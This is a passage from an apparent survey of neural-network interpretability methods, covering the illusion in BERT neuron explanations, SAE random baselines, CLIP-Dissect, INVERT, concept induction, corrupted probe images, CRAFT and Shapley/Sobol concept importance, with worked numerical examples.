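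Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two properties of BERT's sentence vectors. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, which they confirmed by training a linear classifier that easily told most of the corpora apart. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together.

A two-dimensional example shows how these properties produce the illusion. Suppose each corpus contains three tight clusters of hundreds of similar sentences each. Neuron 1 is the first coordinate, and the random direction has weights (0.6, 0.8).

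| Corpus | Cluster | Position | Neuron 1 | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | songs | (5, 1) | 5 | 3.8 |
| Quora | mathematics | (3, 4) | 3 | 5.0 |
| Quora | programming | (2, 2) | 2 | 2.8 |
| Novels | taking out an object | (−1, −4) | −1 | −3.8 |
| Novels | flirtation | (−3, −1) | −3 | −2.6 |
| Novels | quoted speech | (−4, −3) | −4 | −4.8 |

For neuron 1, the top ten Quora sentences are all about songs, and the top ten from novels all describe someone taking out an object. For the random direction, the themes are mathematics and flirtation. Every direction has some cluster at its far end, so every direction appears to have a meaning. But along neuron 1, sentences go from programming to mathematics to songs because the clusters lie in that order, rather than becoming gradually more song-like.

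Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which sentences with the concept become more common, whatever the starting point.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction, like the songs in the example.

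To test whether local concepts explain the patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar a direction's top ten sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space. If a pattern comes from a cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), although it was significant at the 5% level in only two of the four corpora taken separately. They conclude that the patterns come primarily from local geometry. Scores this low support the view that clusters contribute to the patterns, but don't show that they are the main source.

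Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Readers of these lists can easily check whether the same examples recur for many neurons. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, since it persisted after the team removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

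### Words that become more common along a neuron

BERT does have some global concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for them using words as stand-ins for concepts, choosing the 915 tokens that appear at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a token became steadily more or steadily less common from one group to the next. In a single corpus, 22.7–29.6% of neuron-token pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% when the groups were in random order.

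Far fewer pairs passed in several corpora: 7.4–10.9% in two, 3.0–4.2% in three and 1.9% in all four. The probability of a pair passing by chance is 1.7% in a single corpus but below one in ten million in all four, so some directions have a consistent relationship with a word in very different kinds of text. The tokens with the most neurons related to them in this way were mainly punctuation and grammatical words, including the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "was".

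Still, more than nine in ten of the pairs that passed in one corpus failed in at least one other. In novels and the question-answering text, 7.4% of pairs passed in both: 5.9% changed in the same direction, and in the other 1.5% the word became more common along the neuron in one corpus and less common in the other. One would expect this from dataset-level concepts, and no amount of data from a single corpus would reveal it.

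Even if a neuron encodes a global concept, that concept may be hard to identify from the neuron's top ten sentences. Each sentence involves several concepts, so the ten may also share something unrelated. A direction may also combine many concepts. If it combines ten, each of the top sentences may represent a different one, and a reader would see no pattern.

### Random baselines in newer language models

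Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one layer of one version of BERT and looked only informally at layers 2 and 7. Members of the team did the annotation. The neurons they studied were coordinates of the residual stream, and hidden units inside a layer might have clearer meanings. More recent studies have also used a random baseline, on larger models and mostly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. A language model usually writes an explanation of each feature from texts that activate it, then uses the explanation to predict which other texts will activate it.

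Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the explanations scored about equally well for both. The gap was larger in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

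These explanations may well be true. Most features in the random networks responded to one token or a few, and a feature that responds to the word "river" can be explained accurately even if the network has learned nothing. In that case, the explanation describes only the text. Neuron 221 has a different problem, because its explanation fails as soon as the text changes.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one variant, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, explanations of these features predicted activity correctly 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE and 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has found meaningful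 features.

That conclusion holds, but the directions were less random than they sound. A vector can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a different, learned direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also points out that the unrestricted parts of these SAEs still learn. The restriction applied to the directions that rebuild the activations, while the weights that determine when a feature is active remained free.

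Another variant fixed those weights at random values, which makes it closer to the random directions in BERT. The SAE could still learn a threshold for each feature and the directions that rebuild the activations. Only about 30% of the features scored above 70%, so random directions did much worse than learned ones in this test, whereas in BERT they matched the neurons. One likely reason is the stricter test. It used 50 texts that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 that didn't, so an explanation that fitted only the top examples would have lost accuracy.

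### Mixed corpora and the whole range of activations

One response to the illusion is to draw the examples from a mixed collection. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used The Pile, which combines code, books, academic papers and other text. They studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights closely match one token, so that an active neuron raises that token's probability. Each of the 50 sets of top examples they checked came from at least two parts of The Pile, and most came from three to five. These neurons are also less likely to be misread, because their output weights give evidence of their function that doesn't depend on any corpus. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines top examples from chatbot conversations and web pages for newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

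But mixing corpora can hide the illusion instead of removing it. If the novels and Quora questions in the two-dimensional example were combined, the top ten for neuron 1 would all be about songs, since no sentence from a novel comes close to an activation of 5. For every neuron in BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from each pair of corpora and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a combined top ten would contain nothing from one of the two corpora. Listing the top examples from each corpus separately is safer. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing hypotheses on several datasets, as does *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025).

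Another response is to look beyond the top examples. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the research group EleutherAI divides a feature's activations into ten bands and takes examples from each. This should expose local concepts. Along neuron 1, a reader would see mathematics and programming in the middle bands and realize that songs were only at the top. Sampling from each band wouldn't expose a dataset-level concept, which changes consistently along the whole direction within a single corpus. Ruling out both kinds of concept requires examples from the whole range in several corpora. Many studies still rely on the top examples, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes using the ten highest-activating sequences as standard.

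### Building inputs for BERT neurons without a corpus

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, use no corpus at all. Their method, Feature Textualization, instead uses gradients to construct the input that activates a neuron most. They start with a random mixture of all 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary, placed where a single word would go. They then adjust the mixture for 5,000 steps, following the gradient of the neuron's activation and keeping BERT's weights fixed. Finally, they look for the real words whose vectors are most similar to the result.

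The results for single neurons were unreadable. Across 924 neurons from all 12 layers, the constructed inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word for each neuron. The average cosine between a constructed input and its nearest word was only 0.12, while "sofa" has a cosine of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". The words nearest to one neuron's constructed input were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate".

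Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words, and that naming a neuron after a word is unfaithful because words reach only about 3% of its possible activation. The comparison with 42.5 is weak evidence for this. The constructed inputs lie in a part of the space that contains no real words, so BERT never receives anything like them in normal use. A neuron could respond to only one real word and still respond far more strongly to an artificial vector. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs may be adversarial, and suggest a constraint that keeps them closer to real words.

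The method worked better for groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and constructed one input for the whole group. With 10 neurons, the word nearest to this input was never the original. With 100 neurons, it was the original in 48% of cases, and with 250, in 67%. Because the word determined the group, this mainly shows that the method can recover a word from neurons already known to respond to it, not that BERT stores each word in about 250 neurons.

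Feature Textualization also can't settle what neuron 221 does. Baeumel and colleagues built inputs only one word long, whereas the patterns in Quora questions, Wikipedia and novels involved whole sentences. Longer inputs are possible, but they would probably be no easier to read without a constraint that keeps them close to real language.

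## Naming neurons by ranking images

Sorting real photographs by how strongly they activate a neuron takes only forward passes, and the photographs are easy to interpret, whereas inputs constructed with gradients can be unreadable. The difficulty is turning the sorted photographs into a name. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP's scores for each image, INVERT uses labels that people have given to whole images, and concept induction uses lists of the objects in each image and a large hierarchy of concepts. Unlike Network Dissection, these methods don't require knowing which pixels show the concept.

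### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng describe CLIP-Dissect in three steps:

1. CLIP scores every probe image against every word in the concept vocabulary, by default the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method records the neuron's average activation for each one.
3. The neuron gets the word whose scores best match its activations.

There are several ways to measure the match. The obvious choice, cosine similarity between the scores and the activations, named only 15.9% of the output neurons of a ResNet-50 correctly. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and it named 95.0% correctly. For a word t, it is

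score(t) = Σ log(1 + w(x) (p(t|x) − 1)) − log p(t).

Here p(t|x) is the probability CLIP assigns to the word t, out of all the words in the vocabulary, as a description of image x. The weight w(x) falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. With weights of exactly 1, the sum would be the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so a single image with a probability near zero could rule out a word. With the actual weights, that image divides the product by at most 500 if it ranks first and by about 33 if it ranks hundredth. The last term, p(t), measures how well the word fits the top images of the layer's neurons on average, which counts against words that fit almost everything.

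The 95.0% accuracy was for ImageNet photographs, which resemble the network's training data. Accuracy fell to 70.5% with Broden and 46.2% with CIFAR-100. All these tests used the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary, and choosing from those is much easier than choosing from 20,000 words.

CLIP-Dissect can also name neurons for things that none of the probe images show, which Network Dissection cannot do. Using probe images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it correctly named 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons and 22 of 59 bird-species neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is possible because CLIP gives graded scores, so a picture without a heron can still fit "heron" better than most other pictures do.

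Hidden neurons have no official names to compare with, so Oikarinen and Weng asked online workers how well each name matched the neuron's top ten images. The average rating was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for random words. Names tended to match images ranked in the top 0.1%, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 20–30% of neurons have no simple description.

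CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in the image a neuron is active, because it averages each neuron's activations over the whole image. It labeled an early neuron that probably detects stripes as "zebra", and it failed to identify one that responds to white backgrounds.

### INVERT

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) use labels instead of CLIP. Their method, INVERT, treats a neuron as a detector and looks for the concept it detects best. It measures this by the AUC, with the neuron's activation as the ranking:

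If we pair every image that has the concept with every image that doesn't, the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation.

A concept can also combine labels with AND, OR and NOT. Trying every combination would take too long, so INVERT builds them one label at a time and keeps only the best few at each stage.

The concept with the highest AUC is usually narrow. For neuron 88 in a ResNet18, the best combination of three labels was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96, but it covered only 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required the labels to cover at least 1%, INVERT combined "public transport", "motor vehicle" and "not car", and the AUC fell to 0.82. The user has to decide how much AUC to give up for a broader name.

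The AUC is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann-Whitney U test, so INVERT can also report a p-value. This gives less protection against unrelated names than it appears to, because INVERT tests a name that it has already selected as the best of many. The p-value is informative only if it takes this search into account. Bykov and colleagues used 1,473 names, consisting of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories. Even for a neuron with random outputs, about 74 of these names would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

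INVERT found the correct class for 73.2–86.9% of the output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, and Network Dissection for 19.1–19.7%. This comparison favours INVERT because Network Dissection measures how much a neuron's activation map overlaps with a marked region of the image, and a classifier's output neuron produces only one number per image. On two segmentation networks, which do produce maps, INVERT scored 98.8% and 95.2%, and Network Dissection scored 95.1% and 95.2%.

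### How one image can change a name

Suppose a probe dataset contains five photographs and the vocabulary is "wheel" and "road".

| Photograph | Neuron's activation | CLIP's probability for "wheel" | CLIP's probability for "road" | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel in a workshop | 9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | wheel |
| Empty road | 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | road |
| Car on a road | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | wheel, road |
| Beach | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | none |
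| Kitchen | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |

A simplified CLIP-Dissect might multiply each concept's probabilities for the top two photographs. "Wheel" gets 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and "road" gets 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so it would name the neuron "wheel". INVERT gives the same name because "wheel" has the higher AUC. The photographs with wheels have activations of 9 and 6, and the others have 8, 2 and 1. If each photograph with a wheel is paired with each one without, the one with a wheel has the higher activation in five of six pairs (an AUC of 0.83). For "road", the same comparison gives four of six (0.67).

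If we remove the photograph of the wheel in the workshop, the top two photographs are the empty road and the car, so "wheel" scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and "road" scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The AUC falls to 0.67 for "wheel" and rises to 1 for "road". Both methods now label the neuron a road detector, although the neuron hasn't changed.

Leaving a whole kind of photograph out of the collection can change a neuron's name, though a single photograph among thousands rarely does. Networks trained on ImageNet are known to rely on Chinese watermarks for some classes. Using 50,000 ImageNet photographs, INVERT named neuron 154 of a ResNet18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images overlaid with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text, each labelled accordingly. The name changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

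Neuron 154 also has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", which suggests that the network recognizes cardboard boxes partly by watermarks. The 100 new images supplied both the name and the evidence that had been missing, so INVERT could confirm this spurious feature only because Bykov and colleagues already suspected it.

### Concept induction and fresh images

A method that picks the best name for one collection will tend to favour names that fit that collection partly by accident. Testing the name on images that played no part in choosing it is a stronger test, because such accidents are unlikely to recur. Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University includes this test in its method. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, trained a version of ResNet-50 to recognize ten kinds of scene, then named the neurons in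 a late layer as follows:

1. Collect the images that activate the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and those that activate it to at most 20%.
2. Match the objects that annotators listed for each image to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia.
3. Use a logical reasoning program to find the class, or combination of classes, that best separates the two groups. Its score, called coverage, is the share of images that it puts in the correct group.
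4. Search Google Images for the name, and use 80% of the results to check whether the neuron responds. The name passes if more than 80% of these images activate the neuron.
5. On the remaining 20%, use a Mann-Whitney test to compare the neuron's activations with those for images of other names.

Neuron 1, for example, got the name "cross walk". It was activated by 88.7% of 186 new images of crosswalks, compared with 28.9% of images found with other names. The figures for the remaining 47 crosswalk images were almost the same.

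Most names did not do as well. *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, a longer paper by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, lists names for 50 neurons, all with a coverage of at least 0.96 on the original images. Only 20 passed step 4. The name "paper towels, jar" for neuron 60 had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images activated the neuron.

Coverage can be misleading when few images activate a neuron strongly. If 5 images do and 995 don't, a name that fits no image still gets a coverage of 0.995.

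Dalal and colleagues ran the same test on names from two other sources. CLIP-Dissect's names passed for 8 neurons. GPT-4, which received the lists of objects and had to identify what distinguished the two groups, produced names that passed for 27. Many of GPT-4's names were whole scenes, such as "kitchen" and "street scene", which are close to the classes that the network had learned. This may explain its success, but these names are less informative about how one neuron differs from another.

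A name can pass the test even if the neuron also responds to other concepts. "Central reservation" passed for neuron 43, but on the images held back for step 5, the neuron was active for 97.5% of images with that name and 85.4% of other images. The difference in activation was still highly significant. Such high rates suggest a lenient definition of "active". The tables define it as more than 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the average activations listed beside the rates make more sense if anything above zero counts.

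New images can also mix the same concepts as the old ones. A search for "crosswalk" mostly returns pictures of streets, and neuron 1 also responded to other pictures of roads, so the test doesn't rule out that the neuron detects streets in general.

The group has since applied a similar procedure to text. Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, named 53 neurons in a small network that sorts news stories into four topics. They took distinctive words from the stories that activated each neuron and mapped them to dictionary concepts. GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences with the concepts and 20 without. When the names were tested on half of these sentences, 31 passed, and 25 of those also passed on the other half.

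Das and colleagues report that 23 of the 25 were statistically significant, but some of the statistics conflict. For 20 neurons, the z-score is the largest possible with ten sentences per group. A neuron can only get that score if every sentence with the concepts activates it more than every sentence without them. The percentages in the same table show that this isn't true for 15 of these neurons. The pass counts are more trustworthy than the p-values, though each is based on only ten sentences.

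### Corrupted probe images

Someone can also cause a neuron to be misnamed by altering the probe images. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) imagine an auditor who uses images supplied by the developer to check a network for neurons that respond to skin colour. They tested Network Dissection and MILAN, a method that uses a trained captioning model to describe a neuron's top images.

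Even random noise, added to every probe image, changed some of the neurons' names. The table shows the results for the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a network that classifies scenes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the images looked unchanged at both noise levels.

| Standard deviation of noise | Names changed, Network Dissection | Descriptions changed, MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6% | 29% |
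| 0.05 | 18% | 42% |

MILAN writes free text, so Srivastava and colleagues counted a description as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a threshold. They set the threshold by judging 500 pairs of descriptions themselves.

Deliberate alterations had a much larger effect. Srivastava and colleagues changed fewer than 10% of the images, and no colour value by more than 4 steps out of 255. This changed the name Network Dissection gave to 96% of the neurons they tested in the same layer. When they tried to produce a particular wrong name, they succeeded 49% of the time, or 57% when they allowed changes of up to 6 steps. In one case they changed a neuron's name from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 of 63,296 images. In a similar test with MILAN, the network's accuracy on the probe images fell by less than two percentage points, so checking accuracy would probably not have revealed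 the alterations.

Srivastava and colleagues designed each alteration for a specific neuron, so these percentages don't mean that one altered collection would rename a whole layer. The researchers also didn't test CLIP-Dissect or INVERT. Both methods rank images by the same kind of activations, so they are probably vulnerable too, but we can't infer the rate from these results.

A neuron renamed "bed" through manipulation does respond to the altered photographs of beds, but this doesn't show that it responds to ordinary beds. Running the method again on images from an independent source would test whether it does.

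TCAV is vulnerable in a different way, because it derives its concept directions from a small set of examples. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) altered only a concept's example images, changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255, and left the network unchanged. They measured the average sensitivity of a class to the concept, rather than the share of images with a positive sensitivity. They repeated each test with 70 sets of random images for contrast.

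For "stripes" and the class "zebra" in InceptionV1, the average sensitivity fell from 0.69 to 0.29 in one layer and from 0.90 to 0.39 in the next. Brown and Kvinge also produced the opposite effect by altering photographs of corgis, after which TCAV scored corgis as important for recognizing honeycombs.

Ordinary noise had a smaller and less consistent effect. It lowered the score for stripes from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer but by no more than 0.08 in the other three. Images altered for InceptionV1 also lowered the scores in two networks with different architectures, so a manipulator may not need access to the network under examination. Brown and Kvinge warn that one altered set of concept examples could affect many explanations, because many people may reuse the same set.

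### Testing names for neurons

New photographs of a concept can be hard to find. *CoSy* (2024), by Kopf and colleagues, instead uses an image generator to make pictures from the neuron's name. If the name is right, these pictures should activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. According to *LINE* (2026), a newer method for naming neurons, CoSy takes the ordinary photographs from the validation images of ImageNet or Places365 and compares the two groups with two scores, one of which is the AUC.

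This works without labelled images for any concept that the generator can draw, but the result depends on how the generator draws it. A neuron may not activate for the correct concept if it is shown in an unfamiliar style. In Dalal and colleagues' examples, most of the crosswalk images that did not activate neuron 1 were computer-generated rather than photographic.

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, brings 19 evaluation methods into one framework and proposes two sanity checks. The Missing Labels Test removes many of a concept's correct labels, and the Extra Labels Test adds many incorrect ones. A useful score should drop in both cases, but several common scores fail at least one test. These include the AUC, the difference in average activation, and any score computed only from the inputs with the highest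 activations.

A simple example shows why. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs contain a dog, and that a neuron is equally active for all 100 and inactive for the rest. The correct name is "dog". "Poodle" is too narrow, since it fits only 10 of the photographs, and "animal" is too broad, since it fits 400, including all the dogs. (The AUC here counts ties as half.)

| Score | "Poodle" | "Dog" | "Animal" |
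|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the name's images that activate the neuron | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Share of activating images that fit the name | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Intersection over union, counting whole images | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Dalal and colleagues use the measure in the first row to confirm a name, so their test would accept "poodle". The second row's measure resembles a rating based on top images, like the one Oikarinen and Weng collected for CLIP-Dissect, and it can't distinguish "animal" from "dog". The AUC is only slightly lower for "poodle" than for "dog", which helps to explain why INVERT tends to choose narrow names. CoSy's AUC would have the same weakness, because generated poodles would activate this neuron as reliably as generated dogs. Intersection over union is low for both wrong names, but it requires labels for every image, which a generator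 doesn't provide.

### Sets of names instead of a single name

A name with a good score might still change if the probe dataset were slightly different. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures this with a bootstrap, drawing new probe datasets at random from the original images, with repeats allowed, and naming the neuron again each time. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete names, while CLIP-Dissect's were more varied and abstract. This stability doesn't show that Network Dissection is more accurate, because a method with a short list of names has fewer ways to change its answer.

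The same procedure works with any naming method and can produce a set of likely names instead of one. The paper proves a lower bound on the probability that the set includes the desired concept, under assumptions about the candidate names and the similarity measure. A set containing both "wheel" and "road" would be more informative than either name alone.

The bootstrap would reveal the problem in the five-photograph example, because about a third of the resampled datasets would lack the wheel in the workshop. But neither the bootstrap nor averaging TCAV scores over many runs can make up for images or labels missing from the original collection.

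## Measuring how much a concept matters without gradients

A neuron can be labelled correctly and still have no influence on the network's answer. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard, where the concept "grass" may account for much of the network's activations even though the network may not need it to recognize the dog. Without using gradients, Crabbé and van der Schaar score a class by the share of its images that fall inside a concept's region. But if most photographs of St Bernards include grass, grass will score highly whether or not the classifier relies on it.

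We can measure how much a network uses a concept by changing the concept inside the network and observing the effect on the output. TCAV does this with a derivative, which describes the effect of a very small change. A gradient-free method can instead remove concepts or scale them down, then rerun the rest of the network.

### Two concepts that can replace each other

Suppose the score for "fire engine" is min(1, a + b), where a is the strength of the concept "red paint" and b that of "ladder". In a photograph that shows both, a = b = 1. The sum is 2, so the score is capped at 1. A small change to a or b leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are zero.

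Ablating only the red paint leaves the score at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and so does ablating only the ladder. The score falls to 0 only when both are gone. Any measure that changes one concept and leaves the other in place will therefore assign zero importance to both. Shapley values and Sobol indices avoid this by varying the other concepts as well.

A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across all possible orders of adding the concepts. If red paint comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the ladder then adds nothing. If the ladder comes first, red paint adds nothing. Red paint's Shapley value is therefore (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and the ladder's is also 0.5.

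A Sobol index measures how much of the variation in the score is due to a concept when all the concepts vary at random. Suppose each concept is on or off with probability one half, independently of the other. The score is 0 when both are off and 1 in the other three cases, so its mean is 3/4 and its variance is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. There are two kinds of index:

- The first-order index measures the effect of a concept on its own. The average score is 1 with red paint and 1/2 without it. Both averages are 1/4 away from the mean, so their variance is 1/16, and the index is (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3.
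- The total index also includes the concept's interactions with others. With the ladder on, the score is always 1, so red paint causes no variance. With the ladder off, the score is 1 or 0 depending on the red paint, and the variance is 1/4. The average of 0 and 1/4 is 1/8, so the index is (1/8) / (3/16) = 2/3.

The difference of 1/3 is the interaction between the two concepts. Each total index includes all of it, so the total indices add up to 4/3 and are not shares of a whole.

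### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, apply the total Sobol index to concepts that they extract from the network's own activations, so nobody has to collect labelled examples. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut random crops from the images, resize them to fit the network's input, and record one layer's activations for each crop, averaging over positions.
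3. Factorize these activations into a small number of concept directions, 25 in all the experiments, and coefficients that state how much of each concept a crop contains.
4. Look at the crops with the highest coefficients to see what each concept might be.
5. Multiply the coefficients by random masks, rebuild the activations, run the rest of the network, and calculate each concept's total Sobol index.

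Step 3 uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). If the matrix **A** has one row of activations per crop, NMF looks for two smaller matrices **U** and **W**, with no negative entries, that minimize

½ ‖**A** − **U Wᵀ**‖².

The columns of **W** are the concept directions, and **U** holds the coefficients. For example, if two of the directions are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), a crop with the activations (4, 3, 1) has a coefficient of 1 for the first concept and 3 for the second. Concepts can only add to each other, which encourages a division into parts. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

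NMF requires non-negative activations, which many convolutional networks have. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the method and keeps this assumption. A transformer's residual stream can contain negative values, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

The masks in step 5 are random numbers between 0 and 1, one per concept, so they usually weaken a concept rather than remove it. If Y is the class score and Mᵢ is the mask for concept i, the total index is

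Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

To estimate the numerator, one draws a set of masks, redraws only Mᵢ, and takes half the average squared change in the score. In the fire engine example, these continuous masks would give each concept a total index of 0.6 instead of 2/3.

A Sobol index has no sign. If the score were a − b, both concepts would have an index of 1/2, although the second counts against the class. Users have to check separately whether a concept supports the class.

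In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found for this image were "dirt" and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. A heatmap could show that the legs mattered, but not that the network had apparently mistaken them for ski pants. People name these concepts by looking at image crops, though, so the names can be wrong in the same way as other names based on top examples.

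### How CRAFT performed with people and in deletion tests

Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers on new images. Participants studied a few images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then made predictions without an explanation. The table shows their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so 1 means no benefit. ACE is an earlier method that clusters image segments and ranks the clusters by TCAV score.

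| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT with heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best of six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the first task, where the classifier had a bias for people to discover, participants with the full version of CRAFT were right 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those without explanations. In the fox task, participants with the full version did worse than those without explanations (52% against 60%).

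The second row is the most relevant to gradient-free explanation. CRAFT's heatmaps show where a concept appears in an image, and Fel and colleagues usually made them by following gradients back to the pixels. Without the heatmaps, CRAFT did about as well as the best heatmap method in the first two tasks. Small differences mean little, because the concept-based groups had only 22 to 32 members and the heatmap methods' scores appear to come from the earlier study whose design the team followed. The experiment also doesn't test the Sobol indices separately from the concepts.

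CRAFT can also split a concept that looks incoherent. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues showed people five crops and asked them to find the one that came from a different concept. Among 37 laypeople, accuracy rose from 61% for the original concepts to 67% for the sub-concepts. The rise among 36 experts, from 70% to 75%, could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Guessing would give 20%, so people could see what most of the crops had in common even before the split.

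The deletion test is a more direct check on importance. Fel and colleagues ranked the concepts by Sobol index or by TCAV score, removed them from the rebuilt activations one after another, and recorded the class score. On 100,000 ImageNet photographs, the score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. The same happened when they replaced NMF with three other ways of extracting concepts.

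This is good evidence that Sobol indices predict the effect of removing concepts better than TCAV scores do. However, the comparison favours Sobol indices, because the deletion test sets coefficients to zero and the masks used to calculate the indices also shrink coefficients towards zero. TCAV scores are also a weak baseline, since they reflect neither the size of the derivative nor how much of the concept an image contains.

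### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Sobol indices compare the concepts in a list but can't reveal whether the list is missing something. Yeh and colleagues address this with a completeness score, which measures how much of the network's accuracy survives when only the concepts remain. They compute each input's similarity to every concept direction, then train a small network to convert these similarities back into activations. The rest of the original network, which stays fixed, classifies the result. The score is

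completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

Suppose a network classifies 90% of film reviews correctly, and guessing gives 50%. If predictions based on the concepts alone are 88% correct, the concepts' completeness is (88 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.95.

ConceptSHAP is a concept's Shapley value when the quantity to divide up is completeness. With m concepts in total, the value of concept i is

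sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where η is the completeness and the sum covers every set S of the other concepts. The factorials give the share of orderings in which exactly the concepts in S come before concept i. If the answer is the exclusive-or of m independent concepts, any incomplete set does no better than guessing. A concept then adds something only when it comes last, so each one gets 1/m.

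The number of sets doubles with every added concept. For a classifier of 50 animals, Yeh and colleagues used 53 concepts, which have about nine quadrillion subsets, so they estimated the values by regression. The method also uses gradients, which pass through the upper layers of the explained network, to train the small network and learn the concept directions.

Yeh and colleagues tested concept discovery on artificial images for which they knew the right answer. Each image contained up to 15 shapes in random colours and had 15 labels. Only five of the shapes affected the labels, through rules such as "shape 2 or shape 3, but not both". Each method had to find five concepts. Graduate students then looked at the ten image patches closest to each concept and chose the shape that the patches had in common.

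| Method | Correct shapes out of 5 | Automatic alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal components | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| k-means clustering | 3.8 | 0.86 |
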